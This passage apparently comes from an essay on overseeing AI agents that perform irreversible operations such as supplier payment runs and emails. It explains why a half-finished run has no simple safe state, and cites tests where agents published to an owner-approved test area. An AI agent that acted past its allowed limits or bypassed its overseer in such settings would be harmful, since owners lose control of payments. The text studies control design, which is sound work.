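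A backup protects only what the program can restore. Restoring old records would erase any orders customers placed after the backup. The agent can't recall an email or undo what a supplier did after reading it. The mail module can hold a batch as drafts until every message passes its checks, but sending a statement late may delay a payment the firm needs.

Even what counts as a safe state is for the owner to decide. If a payment run stops after 30 of 60 suppliers, she might prefer to pay the rest, ask for the 30 payments back, or leave things as they are until Monday. Her choice could depend on which suppliers are waiting and what their contracts require. An overseer can't work this out from its policy unless she has written it down.

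The agents in Santos-Grueiro's OpenHands tests had a usable fallback because the owner had approved a test area and the release instructions named it. By publishing there, the agents could deliver their work without changing the live system. Releasing software often allows such a fallback, but paying suppliers usually doesn't. When an operation has no fallback, the overseer should check as much as possible before the first step, because refusing a later step may do more harm than letting the agent finish.
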